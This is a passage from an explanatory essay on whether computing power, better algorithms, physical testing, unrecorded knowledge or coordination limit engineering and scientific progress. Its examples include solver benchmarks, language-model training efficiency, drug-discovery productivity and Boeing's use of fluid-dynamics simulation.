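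Other measurements divide the credit more evenly between methods and hardware. A researcher quoted by Overcoming Bias found that mathematics and hardware had contributed about equally to progress in linear programming over 20 years, and that hardware had recently been gaining faster. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, describe an unusually direct test by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider. It used SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false settings that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Chip designers use them to check circuits. Solvers from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019.

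Solvers have kept improving since Bixby's early measurements. Koch and colleagues compared linear and mixed-integer solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites their study and a later one for speed-ups of a thousandfold to a millionfold since the early 2000s, from algorithms and hardware combined. Many problems that were once unsolvable in practice now take seconds or minutes.

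### Are solvers typical?

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson object that the council's evidence came only from linear solvers. They therefore searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found 113 families of algorithms, each consisting of the exact methods for one problem. They counted a new method as an improvement if the number of steps it needed in the worst case grew more slowly as the problem got larger.

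About half the families had barely improved, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because someone replaced an exponential-time method with one whose running time grows much more slowly. Improvement in the rest depended heavily on problem size. For problems of size 1,000, 18% of families had improved faster than hardware, compared with 30% for a million and 43% for a billion. The median family improved by 6%, 15% and 28% a year at these three sizes, and overtook hardware only at about a trillion.

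For a typical problem of moderate size, then, hardware contributed more than better methods did. This seriously weakens generalisations from solvers, but the count leaves out much of what engineers use, including approximate methods and improvements that make a program faster without changing how its worst-case running time grows. Most of the gains in mixed-integer solvers are of the second kind, since their worst-case running time remains exponential.

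A method can also look excellent on paper but be useless in practice because each step takes too much computation. Sherry and Thompson checked for this by reconstructing full step counts for 65% of the families, and the gains hardly changed. The best-known exception is matrix multiplication, which engineering software does constantly. The school method takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps. Researchers have lowered the exponent for decades, but Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of the record-holding methods from 1990 onward.

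That line of research has ended. Gasarch (2026) reports in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* that Google DeepMind brought the exponent just below 2.3712 in August 2026 and OpenAI reached 2.25 in October. In November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the best possible for arithmetic circuits, the standard model of such calculations. Any further gain has to come from steps that use fewer resources or from faster machines, so for some calculations methods can be improved only up to a limit.

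### The linear programming result of November 2026

Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written solution to one of the main open questions in optimisation, a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming.

An algorithm is polynomial if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Linear programming has had polynomial algorithms since the ellipsoid method of 1979, but their guaranteed limit on arithmetic steps rises with the number of digits in the data, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* Entering a pipe's length as 4.2718 metres instead of 4.3 could in theory require more steps, even though the layout has the same pipes and constraints. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a limit that depends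 only on the number of variables and constraints.

The result settles a basic question about how hard linear programming is, but it won't necessarily make any solver faster. Working solvers usually store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so the dependence that the new algorithm removes rarely slows them down. Many still use the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented nearly 80 years ago. It moves from corner to corner of the region of allowed solutions. Sophie Huiberts, a mathematician who studies the method, said in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) that "nobody's seen it not be fast".

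Earlier breakthroughs in linear programming had different practical effects. The ellipsoid method transformed the theory, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* says that nobody has made it perform well on a computer, despite serious attempts. Interior-point methods, which cut through the middle of the allowed region, did work in practice, and good programs appeared by the end of the 1980s. Even these departed from the theory. *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports that almost all such software now uses a version with rules of thumb for choosing its most important settings. If the new algorithm becomes useful, it will probably be after years of similar adaptation.

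OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture that day. A simplex method that only moves along the edges between exact corners therefore cannot run in polynomial time in the worst case. Huiberts expects little practical effect, because real programs don't work that way. For instance, they shift the constraints slightly, and she and her colleagues had already proved that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time. The smallest counterexample also seems to have about 10 to the power 10<sup>19</sup> dimensions.

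SAT solving offers a parallel. An algorithm announced in October 2026 refuted a famous conjecture about how fast the time needed to solve SAT must grow with problem size. But Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predicts that the new algorithm will never beat the method in today's solvers, which records the cause of each dead end to avoid repeating it.

### Where AI's algorithmic progress came from

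Ho and colleagues studied hundreds of language models and estimated that better methods cut the training compute needed for a given result about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. That is a factor of 2.83 a year, or a halving every eight months.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to find the individual improvements behind this number. The researchers took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains together gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but testing the changes together gave only 7.9-fold, because some of the gains overlapped. Generous allowances for things the researchers did not test, such as better training data,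 raised the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

Much of the missing progress seems to appear only at large scale. The biggest change of the period was the move from the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, which can relate all the tokens in a passage to one another at once. In training runs at a range of sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loose error target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one.

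The reason is that the two types follow different power laws. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove falls as C<sup>−a</sup> for the old method and as C<sup>−b</sup> for the new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a. Setting the two errors equal gives the new method's advantage, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed:

advantage = k × C<sup>1 − a/b</sup>

Here C is the compute the old method would need, and k is a constant. The advantage grows with scale because b is larger than a. If they were equal, it would be the same at every scale.

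When the curves are extended to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a large budget for 2023, an early Transformer has a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text contributes another factor of 3.7, and the other improvements contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, 88% of this gain comes from the first two changes, whose value depends on scale. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, all the improvements together may be worth only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that the paper assumes for ten years of Moore's law.

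The large total is a long extrapolation. The test models had at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and the fitted curves begin at about a millionth of the 2023 budget. A modest error in the LSTM's exponent would change the answer considerably. The team also found little earlier research on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the difference. Still, the advantage did grow with scale within the experiments, so that part of the finding doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

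The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method forecasters use as a baseline. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token. Gundlach and colleagues assume such a model is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at any scale. As budgets grow, its advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while its advantage over the ordinary Transformer stays twofold. Both figures are correct, but only the second compares it with a method developers might still use. Forecasters who predict that methods will keep improving two- or threefold a year therefore need to specify the baseline.

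### Methods that depend on machines

Supporters of the compute view have two replies. The first is that people find good methods by experiment, and experiments need computers. Overcoming Bias suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but that most need too much computing power to try until hardware improves. This would explain why algorithms and hardware have improved at similar rates, even though large companies make chips and small groups of specialists write most algorithms.

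Chess suggests that a better method can run on an old machine and still take newer machines to find. Deep Blue needed special hardware to beat Kasparov in 1997, but by one estimate the modern program Stockfish would have played at about his level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. However, Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by having volunteers' computers play thousands of games, which nobody could have done in 1994. In a draft of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), quoted by Overcoming Bias, Katja Grace attributed about half of the progress in both chess and Go to hardware, though the data were very noisy. She also found about half for a set of physics simulations, even though she had picked those because software had visibly improved them.

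The reply is weaker for methods that people discover by reasoning. The two 1971 methods for search trees did not depend on large experiments. Sherry and Thompson found that researchers improved 34% of the known algorithm families during the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades, when they had vastly more computing power. Many families may already have reached their mathematical limit by then, so the decline doesn't prove that hardware was irrelevant, but it is evidence against the idea that hardware was these researchers' main constraint. AI has since begun to supply mathematical ideas too, and when a model does the reasoning, even an idea that a person could work out on paper takes computing power. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from a single unreleased model, including a way to compute exact Fourier transforms, which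 split a signal into its frequencies, in fewer than n log n steps.

The second reply is that many methods are worth using only on large machines. The Transformer's growing advantage is an example. Gundlach and colleagues add that such a method may look unremarkable or even worse than the old one in a small trial, so a laboratory without much compute could miss it. Some solvers also suit only certain hardware. *cuPDLP-C* (2023) describes a linear programming solver written for graphics chips, which perform many simple operations in parallel. Its developers ran it on an Nvidia H100 and conventional solvers on an ordinary desktop processor. This is a reasonable way to find the faster combination, but it cannot separate the program's effect on speed from the chip's.

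### Dividing the credit

If the speedups from better methods and faster machines simply multiplied, dividing the credit between them would be easy. In the production-planning example, hardware contributed three of the 7.6 factors of ten, or 39%, and algorithms contributed the rest. Even then, each one's share would depend on the size of the problem. Suppose an engineer switches from the n<sup>3</sup> method to the n log n method and also buys a computer a thousand times faster. Measured in factors of ten, the new method accounts for 63% of the improvement for a problem of size 1,000 and 78% for one of size a million.

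Language models are a harder case, because the value of a method depends on how much compute it gets. With a small compute budget, the methods of 2023 are worth about 20 times those of 2012, and with a large one, about 3,360 times. This 168-fold difference appears only when the new methods and the large budget are combined, so crediting it to methods is as arbitrary as crediting it to compute. The regressions on chess, weather and the other fields could not separate the two either.

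The SAT experiment ran new programs on old machines and old programs on new ones, which at least clearly defines the contributions of software and hardware. It still leaves out the work and computing needed to develop the new programs, because the 2019 solvers that ran on 1999 computers came from 20 more years of research on faster computers.

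## The view that testing, knowledge and coordination set the pace

Faster machines and better methods both shorten calculation, but neither can speed up an engineering project by much if most of its time is spent on other things. The best-known current statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and spreading them through organisations each have their own speed limits. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades. Their examples come mostly from hospitals, courts and insurers, but the limits they describe also apply to engineering.

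Some people who expect much faster progress accept that such limits exist. Walker points out in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has named the speed of the real world, scarce data and regulation as limits on what intelligence can achieve. The two sides disagree about how far AI can get around them.

### Tests take calendar time

Builders usually judge a batch of concrete by its strength after 28 days, because it goes on hardening for weeks, and a faster computer does not shorten that wait. The delay is worse when engineers need the result of one test before they can choose the next. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they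 would have to find, make and test possible improvements, probably several times over.

Running tests side by side helps, but at a rising price. Suppose an engineer wants the highest load that a bracket can bear for its whole working life. There are 1,000 possible answers, each test takes six weeks, and a bracket that survives one load would survive any smaller one. If k tests run at once, they divide the remaining range into k + 1 parts, so the engineer needs enough rounds, r, that

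(k + 1)<sup>r</sup> ≥ 1,000

| Tests at once | Rounds | Weeks | Brackets tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| 9 | 3 | 18 | 27 |
| 31 | 2 | 12 | 62 |
| 999 | 1 | 6 | 999 |

More money buys less and less time, and the job never takes under six weeks.

Computing can shorten this process without speeding up any test. If a simulation narrows the 1,000 possibilities to ten, the same nine test rigs can finish in one six-week round instead of taking 18 weeks. An AI that plans experiments well could also reduce the number of rounds. The final round is still needed unless engineers accept the simulation in place of the test, as designers of aircraft and nuclear weapons have partly done.

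Dasey, in *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps*, makes an exception to this delay for mathematics and computer science, where a proof checker can validate an AI's theorem almost at once. By contrast, someone has to make a new material before anyone can test it, and the pace of a drug trial depends on how fast the disease progresses and how fast patients can be recruited. The burst of AI results on matrix multiplication and linear programming in late 2026 is consistent with this difference. It shows only that AI has got furthest where checking is quick, not that other fields will be slow.

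### Drug discovery

The main historical case is the pharmaceutical industry. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, a 2012 paper by the analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues, found that the number of new drugs US regulators approved per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. That is roughly a hundredfold fall over sixty years. By 2010, research spending averaged $2.17 billion per new drug, including spending on failed drugs, according to *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, a blog post about the paper.

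The paper named this pattern Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell contrasted it with progress in the tools of drug research, which had improved about as fast as computer chips. DNA sequencing had improved even faster. If screening, sequencing and computing had been the scarce inputs, drugs should have become much cheaper to find.

The 2012 paper gave four main explanations. New drugs have to beat old ones that are now cheap generics, which the paper compared to requiring every new pop song to be better than the Beatles. Regulators add safety requirements after each scandal and seldom remove them. Companies had got used to adding staff and money to projects. They had also overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a molecule's chances in patients.

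A simple model shows how mass screening can disappoint. Suppose the benefit of each candidate molecule varies along a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and a laboratory test gives every molecule a score. The correlation between score and benefit is ρ, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. A company screens N molecules and develops the one with the highest score. On average its benefit, in standard deviations above the typical candidate, is

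benefit = ρ × m(N)

Here m(N) is the average size of the largest of N random draws from the curve. It is 3.24 for a thousand molecules, 3.85 for ten thousand and 4.86 for a million. With ρ at 0.5, screening a million molecules instead of a thousand raises the benefit from 1.62 to 2.43. A better test, with ρ at 0.75, gives the same benefit with only a thousand molecules. Scannell and Jim Bosley made this argument at length in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). They calculated that raising the correlation by 0.1 can help as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many molecules.

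Eroom's law is still weaker evidence against computing than it looks. It counts approvals, not how much good each drug does. Nobody knows how steeply approvals per dollar would have fallen without cheaper tools, and companies may have found the easy drugs first, much as BP drilled the easy sites first. But a huge fall in the cost of screening and computing was not enough to make drugs cheaper to develop.

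The decline has also stopped. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars had risen since about 2010. They credited better information about which proteins to target, some of it from human genetics, and greater willingness to drop weak candidates. Companies had also moved toward rare diseases and cancers. Better information about targets raises ρ, so the recovery fits the explanation above. But cheap DNA sequencing helped supply that information, so the brute-force tools may have improved drug discovery after a delay of decades.

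Early results for AI-designed drugs are mixed, as the model would predict. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues counted the molecules from AI-focused companies that had finished each phase of testing. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 had succeeded, about the industry average. Ten drugs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the figures suggest that AI became good at designing safe molecules before it became good at predicting which ones would help patients.

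Rentosertib, from the company Insilico Medicine, is a harder test, because AI proposed both the protein to target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, the amount of air that patients could breathe out over 12 weeks rose by 98 ml in the 18 who took the highest dose and fell by 20 ml in the 17 who took a placebo. With groups this small, the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the result is promising but not conclusive. Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug, and the trial results came nearly four years after that. Faster design work would not have shortened those four years.

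Zasocitinib, which chemists designed with heavy use of physics simulation, got further. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that the drug had succeeded in two large phase 3 trials against the skin disease psoriasis. An approved drug already targeted the same protein, so computing helped to find a better molecule for a target whose biology people largely understood.

Amodei gives a good reply to the argument from slow trials in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients to detect any benefit. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. AI that found much better drugs would therefore shorten recruitment. It would do less to speed up trials for a disease that develops over ten years, unless regulators accepted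 an early sign of success, such as a blood test result, in place of the final outcome.

### Knowledge that nobody has recorded

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found none that had succeeded from written instructions alone. The successful laboratories had spent time with people who had already built one. Cosmos Institute's *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* uses Collins's work to argue that published papers are tidied-up accounts of what happened, and that much of the knowledge needed to repeat an experiment exists only in people's memories, so a model trained on every paper would still lack it.

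Engineering firms depend on such knowledge too. *The Ground Remembers* retells a story from Kim Clark, who studies how companies design products. American car engineers had known for years how to arrange an engine compartment to keep noise and vibration at a pleasant level, but nobody had written it down. When manufacturers moved to smaller cars, the engineers' feel for where things should go no longer worked, and the hoods vibrated on the first test drives. In this second-hand account, the engineers' skill was both unwritten and incomplete. It covered only the cars they had worked on, so even a perfect record of what they knew would not have prevented the problem.

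Fred Brooks, a computer scientist who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers, saw unwritten knowledge as an obstacle to the AI of his time in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). Expert systems, the leading form of AI in the 1980s, applied rules that programmers had gathered by interviewing specialists. Brooks thought the hard part was finding experts who knew why they did things, and then extracting what they knew.

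Modern AI has largely removed that obstacle, because it learns from examples. Speech-recognition programs learned to handle accents that no phonetician had written rules for. An AI trained on recordings of thousands of engineers routing pipes on screen could pick up habits that none of them could explain. A model with enough training compute can therefore learn things that people know but cannot put into words, provided that someone has recorded the work.

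The argument is much stronger for facts that nobody has recorded. The AI agents that modelled a ceiling from images without true scale could not determine how far away the pipes were. An agent can ask for measurements or suggest which ones matter most, but someone or something has to take them.

Poor records can also mislead. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a tool that the health-records company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. A capable AI that read the documentation might well have caught this mistake, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect auditing methods to improve, but the mistake came to light through use in hospitals.

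In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing tasks inside real organisations. That takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Cotra asks whether AI could instead learn from games, code and simulations, where experience is easy to get, and carry the skill over. Narayanan agrees that this would count heavily against his argument, as would truly convincing simulations. He also says that a reliable agent for a job such as planning a wedding would be "super convincing" even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he expects costs to fall. At the time, he had seen no sign that more compute alone would bring that reliability.

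Narayanan adds that the harm caused by mistakes matters as well as the supply of data. An AI that writes a poor report wastes an hour of someone's time, while one that orders the wrong steel for a bridge does far more damage. Companies will therefore let AI practise freely on reports long before they let it practise on bridges, however capable it is.

### Requirements that people have to discover

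Brooks's main argument is about deciding what to build. He divided the difficulties of software into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, and include slow machines, awkward programming languages and slips such as a forgotten bracket. Essential difficulties belong to the problem itself, which consists of working out a large set of interlocking concepts and getting every detail right. An example is deciding what a payroll program should do when an employee changes jobs on a public holiday.

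He thought that the great advances of the past had removed accidental difficulties, and that fewer and fewer of these were left. Time-sharing, for example, let programmers see results at once instead of waiting hours for their turn on the machine. But people cannot notice a delay shorter than about a tenth of a second, so speeding up the response beyond that brings no further benefit. He expected a tenfold increase in workstation speed to leave thinking as the main activity of a programmer's day.

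Brooks thought the hardest part was settling the requirements. Clients do not know what they want in the detail that a program needs, and he thought they could not specify a modern system correctly before trying some versions of it. Checking a program mathematically does not solve this, since a proof shows only that the program matches its specification. Much of the complexity is also arbitrary, because a new program has to fit the rules and habits of existing institutions and systems, which different people designed at different times. Similarly, the ceiling over the electrical cabinets has to fit the fire code, the landlord's rules and the cable supplier's standard sizes.

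Software built since then offers some support for this view. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, using 2.6 billion tokens at a cost of $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noted that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google did not release the prompt or say how many attempts it took, so outsiders cannot compare the effort of specifying the system with the effort of building it. Simple operating systems are also a common student exercise with many public examples. Still, the agents needed a very long specification even though writing the code had become very cheap.

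The case also exposes a weakness in Brooks's argument. He assumed that computers would help only to express a design, and that people would still work out the concepts. But the Google agents also did much of the design. If AI can handle interlocking concepts, the essential difficulties remain, but people no longer have to spend time on them. More compute then speeds up the conceptual work, which Brooks thought it could not do.

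AI also makes requirements easier to discover. Brooks himself recommended rapid prototypes, rough versions that let clients see what they had asked for. If an AI can produce ten ceiling designs overnight, the owner may notice the next morning, rather than during construction, that technicians cannot reach the valves in any of them.

Agreement is harder to speed up, because it depends on interests as well as information. An owner who wants more cabinets and a fire officer who wants more clearance may understand each other and still disagree. An AI could find a layout that satisfies both or show exactly what each would give up, but someone with the authority to decide still has to accept the result, and may need time to trust it.

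### The slowest part of a project

Each of these limits would matter less if the rest of a project could make up for it. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967, when discussing computers with many processors, that it cannot. Suppose a fraction p of the total time goes on work that becomes s times faster, while everything else stays the same. The whole job speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

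If computation takes 20% of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, the project speeds up 1.22 times. With unlimited computing power, the speed-up is 1/0.8, or 1.25 times, so the first tenfold increase brings almost all of the benefit. The true figure may be lower, because this calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another. If engineers run their simulations while they wait for a test rig, faster simulation saves no time.

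Brooks used the same arithmetic to argue that removing all the accidental difficulties would make programmers ten times as productive only if those difficulties took more than nine-tenths of their effort, and he doubted that they did. He also reported that most observers credited high-level programming languages, which replaced long strings of machine instructions, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. If so, the same formula implies that at least 80% of the earlier work was of the kind that the new languages removed.

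The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies the idea to the whole economy, arguing that the hardest problems constrain what AI can transform. How much they constrain it depends on which work counts as sped up by AI. For example, a 100-week project might include 20 weeks of computation, 30 of design and paperwork, 15 of settling requirements and approvals, and 35 of physical testing. The table adds one change at a time.

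| Change | Weeks left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Computation takes no time | 80 | 1.25 |
| AI does design and paperwork ten times faster | 53 | 1.9 |
| AI halves the time for requirements and approvals | 45.5 | 2.2 |
| AI plans the tests so that they take half as long | 28 | 3.6 |

The first row shows the simplest form of the argument against computing power, and the other rows show how supporters of computing power respond. If AI runs on compute and can take on more of the work, compute can affect nearly all of the project rather than 20% of it. But the gains are modest even on these generous assumptions. Testing takes up more than 60% of the 28 weeks that remain, and further progress in design would save at most three weeks.

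Amdahl's law also leaves out how people change the work when part of it becomes faster. A team with unlimited computing may compare a thousand designs in the time it once spent on one, and finish on the same date with a better building. A measure of project length would not show that gain.

Organisations can also limit the pace. Kapoor and Narayanan examined about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, which they attribute largely to safety, because the behaviour of complex models is hard to foresee. A critic in *ai is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but objects that this does not prove AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because the slow adoption of older, weaker systems is a poor guide to how long a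 company would resist an AI that did most of its engineering better than its staff.

Coordination becomes harder as projects grow. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of 100 has 4,950. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, includes this difficulty in a model of research. In the model, useful research effort equals the available workers, chips and other inputs, up to the amount that current tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together. Beyond that limit, extra researchers mostly repeat each other's work.

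AI may raise the ceiling a great deal. Copies of a model can start with identical knowledge, without years of training, and can share code, experiment logs and results. Trammell therefore expects that switching from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time jump. But he also notes that the similarity that makes copies easy to coordinate tends to give them the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

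Researchers have barely measured where the ceiling is. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much they achieve in a fixed time. Researchers could then find the point at which more agents stop helping and test how much it moves with better coordination tools, which would show how much of the limit comes from coordination.

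## Whether simulation can replace building and testing

If physical tests take up most of a project, computing helps most by making some of them unnecessary. Aircraft companies, nuclear weapons laboratories and chip designers have worked towards this for decades, while their computers became millions of times faster. Boeing now tests far fewer trial wings than it once did, and the United States maintains its nuclear warheads without exploding any. Chip designers simulate nearly everything before manufacture, yet in a 2026 survey only 5% of them said the first version of their chip was good enough to go into production.

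### The cost of computing turbulence

Air flowing over a wing breaks up into eddies, and large eddies break up into smaller ones until friction within the air stops them. Computational fluid dynamics, or CFD, calculates the flow on a grid of cells, much as a traditional weather model does. The Reynolds number determines how wide a range of eddies the grid has to cover:

Re = speed × length / viscosity

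Here length is the distance from the front of the wing to the back, and viscosity measures the air's internal friction. For a large airliner in cruise, Re is in the tens of millions.

The smallest eddies are smaller than the largest by a factor of roughly Re<sup>3/4</sup>. A grid that captures them all needs about that many cells in each of three directions, or Re<sup>9/4</sup> altogether. Smaller cells also require shorter time steps, which adds another factor of Re<sup>3/4</sup>:

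computation ∝ Re<sup>9/4</sup> × Re<sup>3/4</sup> = Re<sup>3</sup>

If the Reynolds number rises tenfold, the grid needs 5.6 times as many cells in each direction, or 178 times as many in total. The calculation also needs 5.6 times as many time steps, so it takes 1,000 times as much computing. A one-tenth scale model in a wind tunnel, at the same speed and in the same air, has a tenth of the real aircraft's Reynolds number. If performance per dollar grew 49% a year, as it recently has for AI chips, an engineer who could just afford to compute the flow around the model would have to wait 17 years to compute the flow around the aircraft on the same budget.

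Engineers designing an airliner calculate only part of the flow and use simpler formulas for the rest. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan (2016), in *On the role and challenges of CFD in the aerospace industry*, describe the main ways of doing this, based on their experience at Boeing. The table lists them in order, starting with the one that needs the most computing power.

| Method | What the computer calculates | What simpler formulas cover | Typical use |
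|---|---|---|---|
| Direct numerical simulation | Eddies of every size | Nothing | Research on simple shapes |
| Large-eddy simulation | Large eddies | Small eddies | Studies of noise and vibration |
| Reynolds-averaged simulation | The average flow | All the turbulence | Fairings, rear fuselage, early work on flaps |
| Potential flow with a boundary layer | Smooth flow away from the surface | Friction and turbulence close to the surface | Wings in cruise |

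The method that needs the least computing works surprisingly well for an airliner in cruise, because friction matters only in the wake and in a thin layer next to the surface. TRANAIR, one of Boeing's main design programs, uses this method. Simulation has therefore succeeded in designing cruise wings in large part because the problem is easier than most.

Take-off and landing are much harder to simulate. The wing extends slats at the front and flaps at the back, the air separates from some of the surfaces, and swirling flow from one part runs into the next. When several groups simulated the same wing with its slats and flaps extended, even the better results overestimated its maximum lift. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan thought coarse grids and faulty turbulence formulas contributed about equally to such errors. More computing power allows finer grids, but correcting the formulas requires a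 better understanding of the physics.

One program also gave several different values for the lift on the same grid and under the same flight conditions, depending on where the calculation started. Other programs reproduced at least two of these values. Finer grids seemed to produce fewer different values, though perhaps only because each run took more computing time and researchers had tried fewer starting points. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan denied that CFD was a problem that "would be resolved by unlimited computing power".

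### Fewer wings in the tunnel

Boeing's CFD runs increased 60-fold between 1980 and 2005 while the number of wings it tested in wind tunnels fell, according to a chart it made for a computing conference (Boeing, 2008). The counts usually quoted are 77 wings for the 767, designed around 1980, and 11 for the 787, a generation later.

Boeing also cut its tests of nacelles, the housings around the engines. *The Impact of Computational Fluid Dynamics On Commercial Aircraft Development* (Ball, 2003) put the cost at $150,000 per configuration tested. By about 2000, Boeing was fitting some new engines to the 777 without wind-tunnel tests of the installation.

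Simulation had an advantage in refining designs, because even a slight change to the twist of a wing requires a new physical model but only new inputs to a program. Better methods increased this advantage. To improve a shape, a designer needs to know how drag responds to each of its dimensions. Changing one dimension at a time and recalculating the flow takes 101 calculations for 100 dimensions. The adjoint method solves one additional set of equations to find the effect of all 100 dimensions with about as much computation as two flow calculations, so it saves more as the number of dimensions grows.

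Engineers can sometimes design small parts without testing them in a wind tunnel. Since 2004 the Boeing 737 has carried pairs of small fins on its nose to smooth the air at the base of the windshield. Engineers designed the fins by simulation and ran no aerodynamic tests, but they measured in flight how much the fins reduced noise at the pilot's ear.

These savings come from testing fewer shapes. According to Spalart and Venkatakrishnan, a new wing with its flaps and controls still needed about a year of round-the-clock testing, because engineers have to know how it behaves with flaps at every setting, with ice on it, or after a failure. They use wind tunnels for this partly because of accuracy and partly because of cost. A model is expensive to build, but each extra measurement is cheap, whereas the thousandth simulation costs about as much as the first.

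Suppose a wind-tunnel model costs $500,000 to build and install and each measurement then costs $100, while each simulation costs $1,100. Simulation is cheaper for fewer than 500 conditions. For 30,000 conditions, roughly the scale on Ball's chart, tunnel testing costs $3.5 million and simulation costs $33 million. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, simulation costs $3.3 million, slightly less than the tunnel. Computing prices may therefore fall for a long time with little effect on this kind of testing, then suddenly make it obsolete, if the simulations are accurate enough.

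Ball wanted to go further, with a flight simulator that would calculate the airflow as the pilot flew instead of looking it up in a database. In 2003, one solution took ten hours. The simulator would need 50 solutions a second, which is 1.8 million times faster. At 49% growth a year, that speed-up would take 36 years.

### What happened to time and cost

Boeing took about four years to get the 767 from launch to airline service. The 787 took seven and a half years, even though Boeing tested far fewer wings for it. Boeing launched the 777X in 2013 and in late 2025 expected to deliver the first one in 2027. The 787's delays came mainly from suppliers and assembly, so faster aerodynamic design would have done little to prevent them.

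Aircraft prices also rose. *Effectiveness of CFD for Aircraft Design* (2024) lists a Boeing 707 at $4.3 million in 1955 and a 777-9 at nearly $442 million in 2022, about a hundred times as much. General prices rose about elevenfold over that period, and the 777-9 carries more than twice as many passengers, but a large increase remains after accounting for both. The price of US combat aircraft has quadrupled every ten years.

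Simulation may still have saved money, since the same aircraft might have cost even more without it. Some of the benefit also went into better aircraft. According to Boeing's chart, one of its newer wings is both faster and 21% thicker than earlier ones. Extra thickness makes a wing lighter or gives it more room for fuel. A 1% change in drag matters a great deal to an airline, so an aircraft maker has good reason to use cheaper computing to design a better wing rather than to finish the old one sooner.

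In *Evolution of ACA*, Raj (2020), an engineer from Lockheed, recalls a conversation in February 1991 about the YF-22, the prototype of the F-22 fighter. A colleague asked how many more rounds of design the team could fit in because of its more advanced CFD, and the answer was zero. But in another of Raj's examples, a detailed simulation of a shock wave travelling up an engine's air intake allowed significant weight savings compared with cruder analysis.

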